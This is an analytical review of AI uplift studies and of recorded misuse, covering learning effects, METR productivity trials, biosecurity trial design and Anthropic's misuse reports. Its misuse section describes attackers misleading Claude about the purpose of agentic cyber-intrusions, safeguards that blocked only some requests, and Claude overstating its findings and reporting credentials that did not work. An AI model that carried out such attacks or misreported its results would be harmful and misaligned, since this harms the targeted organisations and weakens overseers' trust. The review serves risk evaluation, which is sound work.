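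The students' ChatGPT logs show a split much like the one in the fraction experiments. About half of the users worked with the model, mostly asking it to explain things, while about a third had it do the work for them. The second group wrote much better essays than the control group while they had AI, but that advantage was gone a week later. Contractor and Reyes conclude that gains last when people use AI to support their own effort. The essay results support this conclusion better than the test results do. On the tests, the two groups' leads shrank by almost the same amount, from 0.44 to 0.29 standard deviations for students who had worked with the model and from 0.33 to 0.19 for those who had delegated the work.

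One likely reason these students learned more with AI, while the people doing fractions seemed to learn less, is that the tasks drew on different kinds of learning. The students needed to understand new material, which a model can explain. Fluency with fractions comes from practice, which people miss if a model does the problems for them. *When AI performs, what remains* (2026) similarly distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill. It cites a trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

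The students in both groups spent about half an hour on the topic, but those with AI spent more of that time reading and less writing. Outside a laboratory, many would use AI to finish sooner, and Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not hold if people study for less time. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) found that gains carried over to later work mainly among people who had used AI heavily while also putting in sustained effort themselves.

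### A month of fake news and twelve weeks of chess

Neither of these studies measured repeated use. Rani, Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), bringing 67 people back for three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot designed to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

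The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, but the researchers had first removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong. People who consult a chatbot about questions it gets wrong would gain less.

Participants' own skill did not improve. At the start of the final session, before they used the chatbot, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy immediately after using it fell with each session, and by week 4 it was 15.3 points lower on new items than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from missing more fakes.

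The lack of improvement is a firmer finding than the decline. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that no group did the same sessions without AI, which limits what the study can show about the cause of the decline. Participants may have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. People did much better at the start of a session than the end-of-session decline would suggest, so part of the drop was probably tiredness or the same switching cost as in the fraction experiments. The study also spanned a month but included only two hours of sessions, split into three 40-minute blocks.

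An experiment with chess players lasted longer and involved far more practice. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 students. All received AI tips at key moments in their games, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they liked. That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others.

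The students who could request help did better in the training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. Requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, although the students knew they were relying on it too much. These students would have done better than the others on a test in the first week, but they did worse on the final test, which both groups took without AI.

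The experiment had no group without AI, so it shows that more AI help can be worse for learning than less, but not that AI is worse than nothing. The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, which may explain some of their lost learning.

Other long studies give mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, a non-randomised study that used 30 months of data and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered exam scores. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better on a decision-making task with AI and neither gained nor lost skill afterwards. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence that customer-support workers learned from using AI.

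### Developers who would not work without AI

In software, many people already use AI every day, which makes it hard to find a control group. This quickly became a problem in METR's trials.

The first trial, in early 2025, is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. Experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Contractor and Reyes, the developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

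METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval that also included no effect.

For the ten developers who took part in both trials, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it in the first trial and 82 in the second. This isn't clear evidence that people learn to use AI well, because the group was small and the tools had also improved. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

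The design also hides much of what people learn. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people alternated between working with and without AI, so whatever they learned from a model could also help them when they worked alone. If regular use had instead made someone slower at writing code alone, the tasks without AI would take longer and AI would look more useful. The trials therefore measure what AI adds to a task for people with their current habits, but cannot show how months of use created those habits.

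The larger problem was that some developers did not want to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the condition without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in that condition. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

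Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 10 hours each without AI and 9.6 hours with it, which is the 4% saving METR measured among the new developers. The tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI would save about 20% of the total time across the ten tasks, but a trial without the tenth task would measure a saving of 4%.

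This selection already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate even for early-2025 tools.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial's data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore had some ability to predict where AI would save time, which supports METR's view that the tasks they were unwilling to submit would have raised the estimate. The reanalysis cannot show by how much, because it covers only submitted tasks.

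METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers do not choose, and trials that assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would be better for studying how people change over time, but METR expects it to make refusals worse and to have less statistical power.

Surveys don't need a control group, but they depend on people's own judgement, which was badly wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt the gain was that large.

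Even accurate figures for time saved can mislead, because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives an example in which people finish the tasks they bring to Claude five times faster, but the implied gain in total output is only about 17%. METR thinks even 17% is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it does best.

### What carries over to misuse

For someone who only needs a finished product, such as a fraudulent message or a piece of code, the results measured while people are using AI matter most. A fraudster doesn't much need to be able to write the message alone, as long as the model keeps answering. The loss of skill would matter if they lost access halfway through. The persistence experiments suggest that they might then give up sooner than someone who had never used AI, but the participants in those experiments had nothing at stake and no other model to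 turn to.

Even that person has to judge whether the output is good. The participants in the MIT study agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks went on, and became worse at spotting fakes straight after using it. If the same happened to someone working from a model's plan, they would be slower to notice a mistake in it. However, the MIT chatbot was nearly always right. People who see a model make mistakes may become more sceptical, as Active Site's participants seem to have done when their belief that the models were helpful fell over eight weeks.

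A model cannot handle a pipette for a novice in a laboratory, so the novice gets the physical practice with or without AI. Missed practice, the most likely cause of the losses in the fraction and chess experiments, would therefore have less effect on manual skills.

That novice could still leave the AI to do the reading, plan the experiments and find out why one failed. After eight weeks, they might have a much steadier technique but be no better at diagnosing failures. Or, like the students who asked for explanations, they might understand the work better than if they had worked alone. None of these studies tested physical skills, so this is an inference from how the learning seems to work.

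Motivation probably matters too. In the chess experiment, students who had already spent more hours a week on chess lost less learning when they had help on demand, but they still learned less than similar students without it. The same may be true of a determined attacker.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests a problem for future misuse trials, which Active Site mostly avoided in 2025. As more people do their ordinary work with AI, some will refuse to join a control group or quietly break its rules, and others may do worse than people who had never depended on AI. A trial could then find a higher risk ratio than an earlier one because its control group was weaker, even if the newer model gave no better help.

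Trials with fixed tasks, including Active Site's, also prevent people from choosing work that suits the model. Developers who could choose their tasks moved towards those that AI did well. Someone with weeks to spend and several ways of reaching a harmful goal could do the same, and a trial with a fixed task would not measure this. They would have less room to adapt in this way if every route included a step that the model handled badly.

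## Recorded misuse: how long people and models worked together

The argument for longer tests assumes that misuse would take weeks of back-and-forth between a person and a model. AI developers have some evidence on this because they investigate accounts that break their rules and publish some of their findings. The cases here come from three Anthropic reports: *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

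| Case | How long it ran | What people supplied | What Claude supplied | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of Vietnamese infrastructure | Nine months | Targets and existing expertise | Advice, code and analysis | Ad hoc searches for threats |
| GTG-1002, an espionage campaign | Not stated, but single operations spanned several days | Targets, software framework, approvals | 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Sustained activity triggered detection |
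| One hacktivist attacking European political groups | About a month | Targets and direction | Reconnaissance, code and checking, through agents | Not stated |
| Rocket builders in Yemen | Not stated | Hardware, engineering direction, a test firing | Guidance software | Internal investigation into weapons work |
| Avian influenza researcher | Several weeks | The research programme | Literature knowledge, planning, data analysis, editing | Not stated |

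In some of these cases, a person did the work and kept coming back to the model for help. In others, people gave occasional directions while an agent (a model that uses software and carries out many steps by itself) did most of the work.

### Months of advice

The longest campaign with a stated duration lasted nine months. A Chinese group used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and apparently broke into major telecommunications companies and government databases. The group's members already knew a lot about the systems they attacked, and they used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst. Nine months of use suggests that they found Claude useful, but doesn't show how much it helped. Anthropic gives no examples of Claude's mistakes and doesn't estimate what the group would have achieved without it.

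The same report describes North Korean operatives who used false identities to get engineering jobs at technology companies abroad, then relied on Claude to keep those jobs. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job. Colleagues also regularly reviewed their code and told them what was wrong with it.

Anthropic says that these workers appeared unable to write code, fix bugs or send a professional message without Claude. The logs include very basic questions, such as how to use Outlook. The workers probably depended heavily on Claude, but the logs cannot show that they depended on it completely, because someone who can do a task alone may never mention it. Anthropic found many of the accounts by following up public reporting and information from partners.

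### Hours of work by agents, minutes by people

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. (GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", is the company's label for people who misuse AI.) The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

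People chose the targets, built the software that ran several copies of Claude at once, and misled the model about the purpose of the work. They then stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorise the use of stolen credentials, and decide what data to take. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

In one of its two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the combined time.

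If all 30 targets had taken as long as the first example, the agents would have worked for 30 to 120 hours and people for one to five hours. A small team could handle many more targets this way, even if its chance of breaking into each one stayed the same. A test that scores success on one target would not measure that gain.

Claude also overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic says that the group had to validate all claimed results carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Careful validation is hard to do in two to ten minutes, so either the checking was quicker than Anthropic's description suggests, or people did some of it outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it.

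### The dispute over the 80 to 90%

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that outside experts soon questioned how autonomous the operation had been. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, critics thought Anthropic had probably inflated its claim and played down the human role. Some suspected the claim was marketing. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

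LeCun's accusation is about motive, and a company with a motive to exaggerate could still be right. The measurement is a more serious problem. Anthropic says it inferred the share from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, but it does not explain how it turned these into a percentage. Work that people did elsewhere, such as building the framework, would be hard to count from Claude's logs.

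Anthropic's descriptions of autonomy also change depending on the comparison. In August 2025, it reported on a criminal who may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, and wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". In November, when it compared that case with GTG-1002, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the August case. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest that "autonomous" is used loosely here.

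Even an accurate figure for the AI's share of the work would not measure uplift. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, many of which already automate tedious work, so machines would have performed a large share of the actions in an attack without any language model. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same people could have broken into without Claude, which we would need to know to estimate uplift.

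Other investigators cannot easily check the claim either. The November report includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let them look for the same attackers. The 2026 report includes traces for several cyber cases, and outside evidence supports some of these cases. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described an attack method that Anthropic later reported in a Russian espionage campaign. This kind of evidence can confirm that an attack happened, but only the company that runs the model can see how much of the work the model did.

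### More agents in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described. The hacktivist in the table was one French-speaking person whose agents worked through a list of 42 targets and broke into at least 14. That person also used Claude to write and debug an attack tool within one session, so the same month included both agents working alone and ordinary back-and-forth between a person and a model.

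People kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, mainly about choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Anthropic also notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. More AI autonomy let people attack more targets at lower cost, but it did not necessarily make each attack worse.

In fraud, a model's long conversations can be with the victims rather than the criminal. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people users could meet. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from more than 4,700 invented personas to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 messages per victim. The studio hired real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls. The scripted fraud scenarios discussed earlier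 instead tested how well a model advises a fraudster.

### Which tests come closest

The Vietnamese campaign and the remote workers resemble extended collaboration, so Active Site's eight-week trial is the nearest match among the studies. But Active Site recruited novices and gave them a fixed task, while the Chinese hackers were already skilled and chose their own targets. The doctoral biologists in Anthropic's trials were closer to the hackers in expertise, but those trials stopped after 16 hours.

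GTG-1002 looks more like a test in which a model works alone with software tools. Human decisions came one to six hours apart, and a stretch of that length would fit into a one-session task, so short tests may capture this kind of misuse fairly well. They could still understate the danger, because a person who spots a false result and tells the agent to continue can rescue a run that an automated test would mark as a failure. They could also overstate it, because a test with a prepared target and a clear goal leaves out the choice of target and much of the difficulty of attacking a real organisation. Only a handful of GTG-1002's 30 or so attempts succeeded.

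Work that lasts several days also requires some kind of memory. In GTG-1002, Claude kept notes that let a campaign resume after an interruption or pass to another operator. In an ordinary collaboration, the person remembers what has failed. A one-session test needs neither, so it cannot show whether an agent would resume work correctly on the third day or carry an early mistake forward.

One-off tests are poorly suited to most of these cases. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, and Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane. A test that scored each request separately would find almost nothing dangerous, although together the requests formed a plan to evade trade controls.

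### How detection shapes the record

These reports cannot show how long misuse usually lasts. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Investigators also have more chances to notice longer campaigns.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each day of misuse has a 2% chance of attracting attention. Investigators would catch 2% of one-day projects and about 45% of 30-day projects. Among 100 one-day projects and ten 30-day projects, they would expect to find two short ones and four or five long ones. Most recorded cases would then have lasted a month, although more than 90% of all the projects lasted a day.

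Other effects can make the records understate how long people and models work together. Skilled people who hide well may continue for months without appearing in any report. A ban also cuts a campaign short, so its recorded length may be less than the people running it intended. The ban may not end the activity, though. In one case, the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude was back within days. People can also move to another company's model, and neither company would then see the whole project.

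The report also says little about misuse of the strongest models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. The models' safeguards may have worked, people may have preferred models that were easier to misuse, or investigators may have missed some cases.

### When the work is physical

Agents can do most of a cyberattack because all of it takes place on computers, but the group in Yemen had to build and test hardware. Its members used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and Anthropic says they returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

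This is the closest of these cases to a person bringing a physical result back to a model. Anthropic does not say whether Claude found the fault or whether a second test followed, and it has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group already had hardware and engineering experience, so the case is better evidence of what a model adds for a capable team than of whether it could replace missing skills.

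In biology, the 2026 report describes five cases, which Anthropic believes are the first that any private company has published. The researcher studying avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, mostly about planning, data analysis and writing. Safeguards on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, and Anthropic judges the help limited and mainly clerical. For another user, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The number of weeks or messages is therefore a poor measure of how much a model contributed.

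Anthropic describes the people in its biology cases as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involves a novice spending weeks trying to make a biological weapon, which is the situation Active Site's trial was meant to inform.

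That absence may mean that such attempts are very rare. But a novice who openly asked for help with a known weapon would probably run into a safeguard almost at once, so an attempt that might have lasted months would leave a record of only a few blocked questions.

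## How the studies differ and what a longer one would need

The table compares the main trials in which some people had AI and others had only the internet. The results come in different units (average scores, odds, or the share of people who finished), so the last column can't be used to rank the trials.

| Trial | Time allowed | Participants | Control | What graders judged | AI access | Result with AI |
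|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 7 weeks, up to 80 hours each | 45, in teams of three | Internet; one team in three | Written plans | Two 2023 models that could refuse | Average score 0.94 times the control's |
| OpenAI | Up to 5 hours | 100 | Internet; half the participants | Written answers | GPT-4, less restricted for experts | 0.25 to 0.88 points more for accuracy, out of 10 |
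| Anthropic, acquisition plans | Up to 2 days | 8–10 per group | Basic internet resources | Written plans | Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4, no safeguards | Average score 1.70 or 2.53 times the control's |
| Anthropic, virology | 2 days, later 4 | PhD-level experts | Internet | Written protocols | Claude Opus 4, later Opus 4.5 | Average score 1.82, later 1.97 times the control's |
| Gupta and colleagues | 6 hours, or 10 over two sessions | 527 | Internet, 6 hours | Written plans | Amazon model before release | Material uplift in one of four weapon domains |
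| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 13 hours per task | 57 | Internet; ten people worked both ways | Answers and computer tasks | Several 2025 models | Odds of a correct answer about 4.16 times as high |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 3 days | 10 | Internet; half the participants | Laboratory results | ChatGPT o1 | 4 of 5 finished, against 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 8 weeks, up to 156 hours | 153 | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Laboratory results | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

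The table leaves out Reflection's trial, in which both groups had a model, and some company trials with few published details. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of this kind. Four do not give the number of participants, and only OpenAI released its data.

### Which differences go with a larger gain

In the written trials, newer models gave larger gains. RAND's teams showed no measurable gain from 2023 models and OpenAI's participants gained a little from GPT-4, while people using Anthropic's 2025 models scored roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as their control groups. The trend is clearest in Anthropic's virology trials, where the ratio rose from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

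But a ratio can also change when the model stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 for the trial in Sonnet 3.7's system card and 1.5 for a later trial of the same model. That difference is bigger than the one Anthropic found between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Gains also look larger on written tests than in the laboratory. The closest comparison is between Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, which both studied novices in 2025 with overlapping sets of models. The written study found that models roughly tripled accuracy, while the laboratory study estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task. Part of this gap probably comes from the hands-on work and part from the written questions, most of which had one correct answer that a model might already know.

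Studies conflict on whether experts gain more from AI than people with less expertise. Using Opus 4 for two days, people with a basic technical background scored 2.53 times as high as their control group, and PhD-level biologists scored 1.82 times as high as theirs. Both control groups earned about a quarter of the available marks, so the starting level does not explain the difference, although the tasks and rubrics might. OpenAI found that experts gained more than students, but its experts also had a less restricted model.

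Skill at getting useful help from a model may matter a great deal, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. Novices often scored below the models they were using, which suggests that more skilled users could have gained more. None of these trials randomly assigned participants to different amounts of training, so none measured how much more they could have gained.

The two longest trials found the smallest gains, but their length may not be the reason. One used 2023 models that often refused, and the other required laboratory work. Either fact could explain a small gain even if the advantage of AI does not fade over time.

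### Why no two trials isolate time

A fair test of time would use the same task, model, participants and grading, and change only the deadline. No two trials in the table come close to this. The RAND and OpenAI trials differed in almost everything. Anthropic doubled the time in its virology trial but also changed the model. In Amazon's trial, everyone who had ten hours used a model for the last four, so nobody worked for ten hours without one.

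The Los Alamos pilot came nearest, because its ratio fell once people could try again, but this is only a hint because the groups were tiny and the expert advised people between attempts.

Researchers can also compare the two groups at several dates in one trial, which keeps the task, participants and grading constant. But the gap in week two of an eight-week trial may differ from the gap in a two-week trial, because people with eight weeks have time to read first or practise a technique. The organisers of the eight-week trial also released tasks at different times, and RNA measurement opened only at session 23 of 39. Hong and colleagues say that this timing and people's freedom to choose what to work on prevent a clean estimate of AI's effect on each task.

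### What the planners and forecasters expected

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial using pilot simulations, which suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of people with access to models would finish the three core tasks.

| Task | Planned: internet only | Planned: with models | Observed: internet only | Observed: with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
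| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners predicted the cell culture result without AI almost exactly, although Hong and colleagues describe it as much higher than anticipated. They were far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They expected models to help most with cloning, by 27 percentage points, but that was the task on which the models often gave wrong advice.

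The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters came closest to the true rates, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest away, with 30% and 40%.

The order changes if the forecasts are compared on AI's proportional benefit. The virologists' two medians imply a ratio of about 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks from all their pooled data. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians is a crude summary of 17 people's views, so this is weak evidence that the virologists understood the models better. But it suggests that the virologists' main error was to overrate beginners in general.

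### How many people it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of people per group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. Dividing gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 people per group.

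| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |

(The formula is less exact for small groups, so the last two figures are probably a little low.)

The eight-week trial had groups of 76 and 77 people. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore probably have missed a doubling in the number of people who finished with models. The trial would have been too small even if the median forecaster had been right, because detecting a difference between 12% and 27% with the planners' intended 90% power and one-sided test takes about 115 people per group.

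The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, two groups of 430 would cost nearly $11 million. Luca Righetti writes in his post for METR that most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure should be lower.

Researchers also disagree about which mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for at least 95% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that false positives set bad precedents in a young field and recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. To detect a difference between rates of 5% and 10%, either standard alone raises the required sample to more than 700 participants per group, and both together raise it to about 1,090.

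After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because regulators do not yet face a simple yes-or-no decision. They would give up on statistical power and aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work. Description has been useful, as the later reading of cloning notebooks showed. But developers do set numerical thresholds and use trials to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a good description will not show whether a rate has risen from 5% to 10%.

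### Getting more from each participant

The number of successes matters more than the number of people. The expected total for a trial with two groups of 430 people is about 65 successes, whereas the eight-week trial had nine.

This limits what time-to-success analysis can do. The method uses information that a final tally discards, because it counts finishing in week three as better than finishing in week seven. It also shows whether AI saves time when both groups eventually succeed. But researchers need about 65 successes to detect a doubling in the rate at which people finish. Cell culture had 95, and the analysis found a difference of about six days. The core sequence had too few successes for the analysis to detect much.

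Milestones produce more successes to count, but a trial that uses them may still lack statistical power. In cell culture, 64% of the control group and 75% of people with models reached the milestone, and confirming a gap of that size would take about 270 people per group. Hong and colleagues write that their milestones came late in each procedure, so they could not separate people who had made good early progress from people who had made none. The organisers had to add a milestone to the warm-up on the second day because few people were passing the original standard, which everyone had to meet before moving on.

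A pilot could prevent some of this by measuring what share of the people who reach each milestone go on to finish. Researchers should measure this separately for people with and without AI, because someone may reach a milestone with a model's help and then be unable to continue alone.

Testing participants more than once also helps. If scores on a test before the trial have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed by a quarter. A short weekly test, with and without the model, could show when the gap between the groups opens and whether people are learning or only copying. The drawback is that weekly tests also show participants what the researchers consider important.

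Giving participants more time may be the most efficient way to gain statistical power. Detecting a rise in success rate from 25% to 50% takes about an eighth as many people as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, though both are doublings. If extending a trial from eight weeks to 32 raised success rates to those higher levels, it would need 110 people and about 3,500 person-weeks in the laboratory, compared with 860 people and nearly 6,900 person-weeks for the shorter trial. Nobody knows whether success rates would rise that much, and more people would drop out of a longer trial. Hong and colleagues suggest longer studies or larger pilots to get realistic baseline rates.

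### Randomising the length of access

To measure the effect of time directly, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI and to a deadline, such as 2 or 16 weeks. The results would show whether short trials overstate or understate the uplift measured in long ones.

A different design would give everybody 16 weeks and randomly assign them to use AI for none of that time, the first two weeks, or all 16. This would show whether the model helps mainly by getting people started. The results would be harder to interpret, though, because people who lose access to a model partway through may do worse than people who never had one, as some of the experiments on practice and persistence found.

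Both designs need many participants. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between conditions takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. That means roughly 3,400 people if the success rates are 5% and 10%, or about 440 if they are 25% and 50%. It would therefore be far more practical to run the first trial of this kind with a harmless project that a quarter of beginners can finish unaided, such as a programming or electronics task, than to repeat the virus work.

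### Who takes part, and how well they use AI

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes conditions that the organisers deliberately made very challenging. The results therefore apply to beginners who had four hours of AI training and no teacher. Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials.

More training would change what the trial measures. Participants with little training show what a typical person would get from a model, while those with months of practice show what a persistent person might get, which matters more for misuse. Adding a third group with the same models and much more practice would let the trial measure both. This group would have to practise on unrelated tasks, or the training would also teach them the biology.

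*Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring people's skill with AI before randomisation and balancing the groups on it. The eight-week trial balanced its groups only on whether people attended in the morning or the afternoon, to ensure enough laboratory space. The groups turned out to be similar anyway, but a trial designed to study AI skill would need to balance them on that skill.

Trials with experts could give an earlier warning than trials with novices, because experts can recognise good advice and ask better questions, and so may benefit from a model sooner. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting such trials now, but he points out that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that the research itself needs closer oversight.

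Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do. In a short trial, each expert could work both with and without AI, with half starting with AI and half without, so that each is compared with themselves. This works poorly over weeks, because experts who start with AI keep what they learned from it when they switch to working without it. A long trial would need separate groups and a good test of ability at the start to account for these differences.

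### Models that change and control groups that use AI

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies described the problems they had met. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and three will probably never be published because of security or commercial concerns. Paskov and colleagues, who include two authors of the eight-week trial, sorted the problems into nine groups and rated how specific each one is to language models. The only group to get the highest rating was the possibility that the model participants use changes during the study.

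Researchers can give all participants the same model version throughout the trial, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. The result then applies to a known model, and others can try to repeat it if the developer keeps that version available. Adding new models during the trial, as Hong and colleagues did, is closer to real use, but the result then can't be attributed to any single model.

A phased rollout is a compromise in which the organisers give each new model to a random half of the AI group first and to the rest some weeks later, so they can compare the two halves. In the eight-week trial, each half would have had fewer than 40 people, and GPT-5 arrived with two weeks left, so the comparison would have detected only a very large difference. A phased rollout would work better in a six-month trial.

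Keeping AI out of the control group is a growing problem. The few people who used AI in the eight-week trial's control group made no difference to its conclusions, but heavier use could. Suppose models raise success from 5% to 10%, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses them with the same benefit. The control group's rate becomes 6%, and the trial needs about 720 people per group instead of 430 to detect the difference. Organisers could limit secret use by supervising people in person, recording which tools they use, and promising them AI access after the trial.

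Some developers will prefer to compare a new model with an existing one, as Reflection did. Reflection could then hide the models' names behind aliases, so participants could not work harder because they thought they had the better tool. In a trial of AI against no AI, everyone knows which group they are in. The drawback of comparing models is that the baseline keeps changing. If each of five successive models improved results by a factor of 1.2 over the last, every comparison would look reassuring, but the total improvement would be a factor of about 2.5.

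### Results that arrive late

The eight-week trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones tested, so critics can fairly question how useful they are.

Some of the trial's findings will stay useful longer than the models it tested. It established how many beginners succeed without AI, which Righetti says had been a major point of disagreement. A later trial could compare its control group with that figure, although the figure will shift as people change how they learn. The chat records also showed which kinds of advice failed, and researchers can test whether new models do better on them.

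In the METR post, Righetti proposes dealing with the delay by running long trials on their own schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the quick tests that developers run before each release. If a trial later shows that a released model is more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can tighten its safeguards. He accepts that this works only when a release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, so a late result may be of little use.

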